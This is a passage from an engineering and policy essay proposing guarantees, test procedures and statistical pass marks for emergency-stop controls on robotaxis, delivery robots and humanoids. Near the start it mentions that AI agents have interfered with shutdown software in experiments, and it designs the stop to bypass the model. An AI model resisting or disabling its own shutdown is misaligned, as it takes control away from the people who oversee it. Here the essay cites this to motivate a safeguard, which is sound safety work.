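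An emergency stop that works without outside help also has to work when the battery is flat. The simplest design uses brakes that need current to stay released, so they come on when someone presses the stop or the battery dies. They also stay on when a crew wants to push the vehicle, so the maker has to provide a way to release them by hand or with an external power supply.

The third guarantee matters because the model itself may be malfunctioning. In experiments, AI agents have interfered with software meant to shut them down. On a taxi or a delivery robot, an ordinary bug is the more likely danger, and keeping the stop separate from the model protects against both. The model should be unable to block, delay or end the stop, or to rewrite any code that carries it out. It can still receive a signal that somebody has pressed the control. A humanoid needs that signal so it can crouch before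 a separate timer cuts the power.

If an emergency stop control stated how long the machine takes to stop and how far it travels, a bystander would know where to stand. A label beside a taxi's control might read "Stops within 2 metres, then locks wheels", and one on a humanoid "Crouches, then powers off after 4 seconds". The bystander needs to know the machine's final state just as much, because no single safe state suits every machine.

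The fifth guarantee does not specify whether anyone at the scene or only the company may release the machine. One answer is to let a person at the machine free the brakes, so that a crew can push or drive it, but keep the automated driving system off until company staff send a second command. Staff would send that command only after looking through the cameras and speaking to anyone at the scene.

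A signal that a machine is driving itself is different from a signal that it will stay put. The California DMV notes that a law passed in 2025 allows driverless vehicles to carry marker lamps that glow turquoise while the driving system is on. A lit lamp is a useful warning that the car may move, but the absence of a light is weak evidence that it will stay put, because the lamp may be broken or the company may never have fitted one. A safer signal needs no power and appears only when the machine is locked, such as a button that stays visibly pushed in.

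Waymo's Jaguar already meets part of the list, because it will not drive itself with a door open. But a stranger is unlikely to know that, anyone can shut the door again, and the door cannot be used to stop a moving car. The guide does not explain whether the door acts through the driving software or separately from it, so an outsider cannot tell whether opening it would still work if that software froze.

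### Tests and pass marks

The pass marks in this table are proposals. The times are judgements about what a crew could tolerate, and the numbers of people and presses come from the statistics below.

| Guarantee | Test | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger can find the control | People who have never seen the machine try to stop it in fire gloves, in the dark, in artificial smoke and beside a siren | Time from reaching the machine to pressing the control | No more than 4 of 181 people fail or take over 10 seconds |
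| It works without a network or staff | Testers block every radio link and flatten the low-voltage battery | Whether the machine stops, or is already locked | 300 of 300 presses |
| It bypasses the learned model | Testers freeze the driving software, or make it demand full power, and press the control; they also cut one wire at a time | Stopping time and distance | Within the stated figures on 300 of 300 presses; no single fault disables the stop |
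| The machine reaches its safe state | Testers press the control at the highest speed at which anyone could reach it, on wet ground and on a slope, with a passenger dummy aboard | Time, distance and the machine's final position | Within the stated figures on every run; the dummy stays in its seat and the doors still open |
| It stays there | Testers shut the doors, restore the network, restart the software, order the machine to leave and have a passenger ask it to go | Movement in an hour on a slope | Under 5 centimetres |
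| It shows that it will stay put | People look at locked machines and at machines that have only paused, by day, at night and through smoke | How many people take a paused machine for a locked one | No more than 4 of 181 people |
| A crew can move it | Four people new to the machine clear a lane without the company's help, on the level and on a slope, with a passenger aboard and with a flat battery | Time to move it 10 metres | 2 minutes |
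| The second guarantee holds for a whole fleet | The company's staff face a simulated outage while responders ring the hotline; halfway through, the testers shut the hotline down | Time to reach a person; time to clear each car without one | 30 seconds for every call; 2 minutes for every car |

A trained officer in Austin needed about a minute and a half to drive a Waymo away with the company's help, so a two-minute limit is demanding for a crew that is unfamiliar with the vehicle and has no such help. Zoox's taxi would fail the test because its parking brake is locked.

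The conditions also interact. Gloves, darkness, smoke, noise, a dead network, a flat battery, a slope and a passenger can each be present or absent, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Nobody will test all of those with enough people. Software testers often cover every pair of conditions instead, on the assumption that most faults depend on only one or two. Six well-chosen scenarios can cover every pair among these eight conditions. One scenario might be a car with a flat battery and a passenger aboard on a dark, smoky street.

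Each person can take the first test only once, because afterwards they know where the control is. A company that has trained most of a city's crews would therefore have to recruit testers elsewhere. Testers don't have to be firefighters, but they do have to wear the gloves.

#### The fleet-outage drill

A drill needs an agreed definition of a stuck car. California's transport regulator defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds from which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. In a filing to the regulator, Waymo (2026) explained that its count for the San Francisco blackout could include cars that were waiting behind other traffic, and that only an expert reviewing each stop could establish whether remote help had been necessary. Somebody would therefore have to watch the recordings from a drill to apply this definition.

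A short drill could miss the problem. On the day of the blackout, some traffic lights were out by noon, but according to the filing, the cars' requests for help did not far exceed the usual volume until about 5 p.m. Testers should therefore start the drill with requests at that day's peak volume. They can avoid blocking streets by sending recorded requests to the remote staff while the cars stay in their depot and a few more stand on a closed course with crews beside them.

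The drill should also use a failure that the company has not already fixed. After the December blackout, Waymo updated its cars' software and set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights, so repeating that blackout would mostly test those two changes. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a mass stranding with a different cause. It was attributed to a concert that overloaded the mobile network, though the concert was not on the street where the vehicles stopped.

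### How many trials are enough

Suppose that a control fails on a fraction *p* of presses. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably open, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The result is called the 95% upper bound because, if the true failure rate were any higher, a test run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20.

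| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(For very small tests the shortcut is a little pessimistic, and gives 30% for ten trials.)

300 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If crews across the country used the control in 1,000 emergencies a year, that rate would still allow up to ten failures a year.

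A zero-failure requirement also rejects many good designs. A control with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure. A larger test can allow a few failures and still support the same claim. Four failures in 181 trials also put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 5%, and the same control would pass a test that allows up to four failures about 96% of the time. The table's figure of 181 comes from this calculation.

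An emergency stop can pass the overall test and still fail often in one scenario. If the 181 people are split evenly across six scenarios, about 30 face each scenario, and all four permitted failures could occur in the same one, such as a dark, smoky street. That would be a 13% failure rate in the conditions where crews most need the control. The tester should publish the result for each scenario, even though 30 people are too few to prove much about any single scenario.

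The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and a test can easily break that assumption. Three hundred presses of one button on one car mostly test that button. Pressing the button once on each of 300 cars is better, but if the stop depends on software that all 300 share, one bug could make them all fail at the same time.

### Faults too rare for a trial to find

Engineers rate factory stop circuits by dangerous failures per hour, and performance level d allows at most one per million hours. Showing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3 million hours of running without a dangerous failure. Running day and night, one test car would need more than 340 years, while a fleet of 3,000 taxis would need six weeks.

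But a dead button looks exactly like a working one until somebody presses it, so the fleet's hours count only if somebody checks the buttons. The interval between checks matters as much as the quality of the parts. If a circuit develops dangerous faults at a rate *λ* and staff test and repair it every *T* hours, the average chance of finding it dead at a random moment is about

λT/2

If an emergency stop develops one fault per million hours, a yearly check leaves an average chance of 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.4%, that it will fail when needed. A daily check at the depot reduces that to about 0.001%. Pressing the button every night when the car comes in to charge may be the cheapest improvement on this list.

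Design analysis lets engineers test in an afternoon for a fault that might occur once in a century on the road. They list the ways each part can fail, then cause those failures on purpose. They cut a wire, jam a contact shut, freeze a processor or let the voltage sag, and check each time that the machine still stops. The analysis can miss faults that nobody thought to list, and it doesn't test whether a firefighter will mistake the control for the charging port cover.

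Field data can reveal both. A company could log every press, including who pressed the control, if known, how far the machine then travelled and whether it stayed stopped. Failed attempts are harder to record, because a car may not detect that somebody spent a minute looking for the control. Crews would have to report those, and the company's cameras could help confirm them. The log would also show how often the control is used, so readers could calculate a rate, which they can't do from existing records of blocked ambulances.

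A software update can undo all this evidence unless the stop bypasses the software, which is another practical reason for the third guarantee.

### What existing assessments have measured

#### Reviews of a company's programme

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best practice on first-responder interactions is the closest thing the industry has to a shared benchmark. The first edition, in 2020, recommended procedures for developers to follow in a wide range of scenarios, according to Automotive Fleet's *AVSC Publishes Guide for Automated Vehicle Interactions with First Responders*. The revised edition (AVSC, 2024) orders cases by severity of risk, recommends what a company's interaction plan should contain, and sorts encounters into direct, indirect and informational ones. In Waymo's guide, working with a roadside crew at the scene is a direct interaction and a call with remote staff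 is an indirect one.

The new edition turned one of its tables into a checklist, which helps small companies remember items such as the hotline number and towing instructions. But a company can complete the checklist without timing any officers as they try to follow the plan.

In 2024, TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, used the best practice to review Waymo's responder programme and found it consistent with industry standards. It also took part in closed-course tests and confirmed that the cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes. Waymo (2024) announced the results in December and called the review the first independent validation of such a programme.

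Those track tests went further than a document review and covered the behaviour that crews complain about, but Waymo's announcement gives no number of trials, no times and no failure rate. A car that ignores one officer in four could still succeed in ten trials out of ten. Fifteen months later, police and firefighters in Austin spent several minutes trying to wave a line of Waymos away from waiting ambulances. That doesn't contradict TÜV SÜD's finding, because a car can recognise officers on a track and still fail at a crowded junction at two in the morning, but the finding was little help in predicting it.

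The announcement, made a year before the blackout, mentions "secure protocols" that Waymo developed with officials in San Francisco and Phoenix for switching a car to manual control. It does not mention network outages or an overloaded hotline.

TÜV SÜD has since audited how Waymo manages its safety case, the argument and evidence that its cars are safe. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff to check that they followed the policies consistently. That is a sensible way to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but interviews cannot show how the cars behave.

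#### Safety cases

UL (2023), an American safety organisation, publishes the main standard for these arguments, UL 4600. Under UL 4600, the company argues, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The standard includes long lists of things to consider, such as a crowd in the street at a fire, with hoses, burning debris, dead traffic lights and injured people trying to hail driverless taxis to hospital.

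The company may exclude such a scene from the conditions in which its cars operate, but then it must argue that the exclusion itself creates no unacceptable risk. The standard gives the example of a car that isn't built for snow. If snow falls unexpectedly, the car stops in its lane, and the company argues that this will happen too rarely to matter much. That argument works for one car in a rare snow shower but is weaker for a blackout or an earthquake, which can stop hundreds of cars in their lanes when the city most needs those lanes.

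UL 4600 requires a company to identify the devices that people use to interact with the vehicle, including stop controls, and make sure that they are suitable and effective. The standard does not cover battery safety, whether remote driving is safe overall, or how to evaluate these devices. A company could therefore follow UL 4600 and still choose an easy test of its own stop control, such as asking its engineers to press it in a car park. The test table is an attempt to specify how stop controls should be evaluated.

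Koopman and Widen attribute part of the problem to definitions. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic faults in road vehicles, defines a hazard as the result of malfunctioning behaviour, and harm as physical injury or damage to people. A driverless taxi designed to stop in uncertain situations is working as intended when it stops in front of an ambulance, even though the delay may increase the risk to the patient inside. UL 4600 covers a wider range of losses, but they point out that it lets whoever writes the safety case define "safe". They propose new definitions, but it would be quicker for regulators to require every safety case to cover delays to emergency crews.

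California's regulators ask for safety cases, but only in outline. The California DMV recognises no single overarching standard for automated driving, so a company applying for a driverless testing permit can choose its own methods and describe how its evidence supports its claims, without submitting all of that evidence. The department may bring in outside experts to review the description, and a good reviewer would ask how many people unfamiliar with the stop control had tried it.

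#### Test methods for robots

Published robot tests specify procedure much more exactly, but most of them measure whether a robot stops for an obstacle. ARRNet's *Safety* (2025), a British procedure for farm robots, has a robot drive along a path of 10 to 20 metres towards a dummy, a trolley or a cardboard box. The robot must detect the obstacle in at least 95% of trials, react within half a second and stop at least 30 centimetres short. Each trial must be repeated at least five times. Five repeats are far too few to verify a 95% detection rate, because a robot that misses 20% of obstacles would still detect five in a row about a third of the time. The tests also take place on firm, dry ground in at least 100 lux of light, so they don't cover the conditions of a night-time fire.

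The American standards body ASTM (2017) has a similar test for driverless factory vehicles, in which an object suddenly appears in the vehicle's path. ISO's safety tests for personal care robots have pass and fail criteria and include stability on slopes and while braking. These stability tests are useful for the fourth guarantee, because a robot that tips over when it brakes has not reached a safe state.

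The best model for the statistics comes from tests of remote-controlled robots used by bomb squads and rescue teams. *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires ten repetitions with no faults, 20 with one or 30 with three to claim 80% reliability with 80% confidence. Testers can run the course under lighting of at least 300 lux or in near darkness, below 1 lux, and a repetition doesn't count if anybody touches the robot or helps its operator. An 80% mark would be far too low for an emergency stop, but the same test design would work with stricter numbers. The methods measure how well a trained operator can drive the robot and don't test whether a bystander could stop it.

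Legged robots have the fewest existing standards. In September 2025, ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* listed no active standards and one proposed test, of how these robots respond to disturbances such as a push.

### Objections

#### Cost

Testing with strangers costs more than pressing a button in a workshop. If each of the 181 people takes an hour and costs $100, the test costs about $18,000. The same people can also judge whether a machine is locked before they try the control. For a fleet of 3,000 taxis, the test costs $6 a car. For a start-up with 50 pavement robots, it costs more than $360 a robot, and the start-up may have several models. A 59-person test costs a third as much, but a good control will often fail it. Small makers could share the cost by fitting the same control in the same place and pooling their results, which would also help responders.

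The cost of the hardware is harder to estimate. A stop control on a taxi has to withstand car washes and years of rain, and redesigning the brakes would cost far more than adding the button. It makes sense to require the control on new models first and have responders keep using door handles and wheel chocks on existing cars.

Drills take staff time, and companies already resist disclosing how they staff these services. The California DMV dropped a proposal to make companies state response times, locations and numbers of staff for retrieving vehicles, after they objected that these change with demand. That objection is fair for figures written into a plan months in advance, but it doesn't apply to a drill, which measures how long the response took that day.

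#### Nuisance stops

A circuit that stops the machine whenever a wire breaks will sometimes stop it when there is no emergency. Three thousand taxis running day and night cover 72,000 hours a day, so one false stop in every 10,000 hours would strand about seven cars a day, and one in every million hours would strand about one car every two weeks. A maker should therefore state a false-stop rate beside its rate of dangerous failures. A few weeks of fleet records would be enough to check it, because false stops, unlike failed stop buttons, are noticed immediately.

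Nobody knows how often people would press the control by mistake or for fun, and this is the strongest practical argument against fitting it everywhere at once. Limiting the control to vehicles that are stationary or at walking pace reduces the harm, and so does the seventh guarantee. A wrongly stopped car does little harm if a crew can clear it in two minutes without phoning anyone, but it can hold up an ambulance if clearing it takes a tow truck. A company that cannot offer the seventh guarantee therefore has a good reason to be cautious about offering the first.

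#### Premature standards

Rules written too early can lock in a poor design. Novanta, which is helping to write the safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots, says one of the working group's central challenges is avoiding "overly prescriptive requirements." The California DMV removed a step from its permit process because it might have delayed changes that improve interactions with responders.

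Companies raised related objections to the department's draft rules on manual overrides, arguing that vehicle design is a federal matter, that vehicles without manual controls could not comply, and that publishing instructions for an override would invite misuse. The department agreed to limit the requirements to vehicles that have an override. This creates a poor incentive, because a company can now avoid the requirements by leaving the override out.

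The seven guarantees describe results because the objection to specifying parts is a good one. A maker could meet the first with a button, a lever or a pull cord. But results still need a test. California's DMV dropped a detailed list of emergency vehicles that a car must identify in favor of a broader duty to detect and respond to any active emergency vehicle as the traffic code requires. The broader duty is better, but the company certifies that its own cars meet it.

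The pass marks are less certain than the guarantees. Ten seconds may be too long to allow for finding a control, and 5 centimetres of movement may be too much if somebody is trapped under a wheel. A regulator could first require companies to run the tests and publish the results, then set binding limits after a year or two. This approach could start now for taxis and delivery robots, since everyone agrees that they should stop and stay still. Engineers do not yet know how hard a falling humanoid hits or how reliably it can crouch, so a binding limit for humanoids would be guesswork. Makers could start printing a label that describes the stop now, because it doesn't depend on that data.
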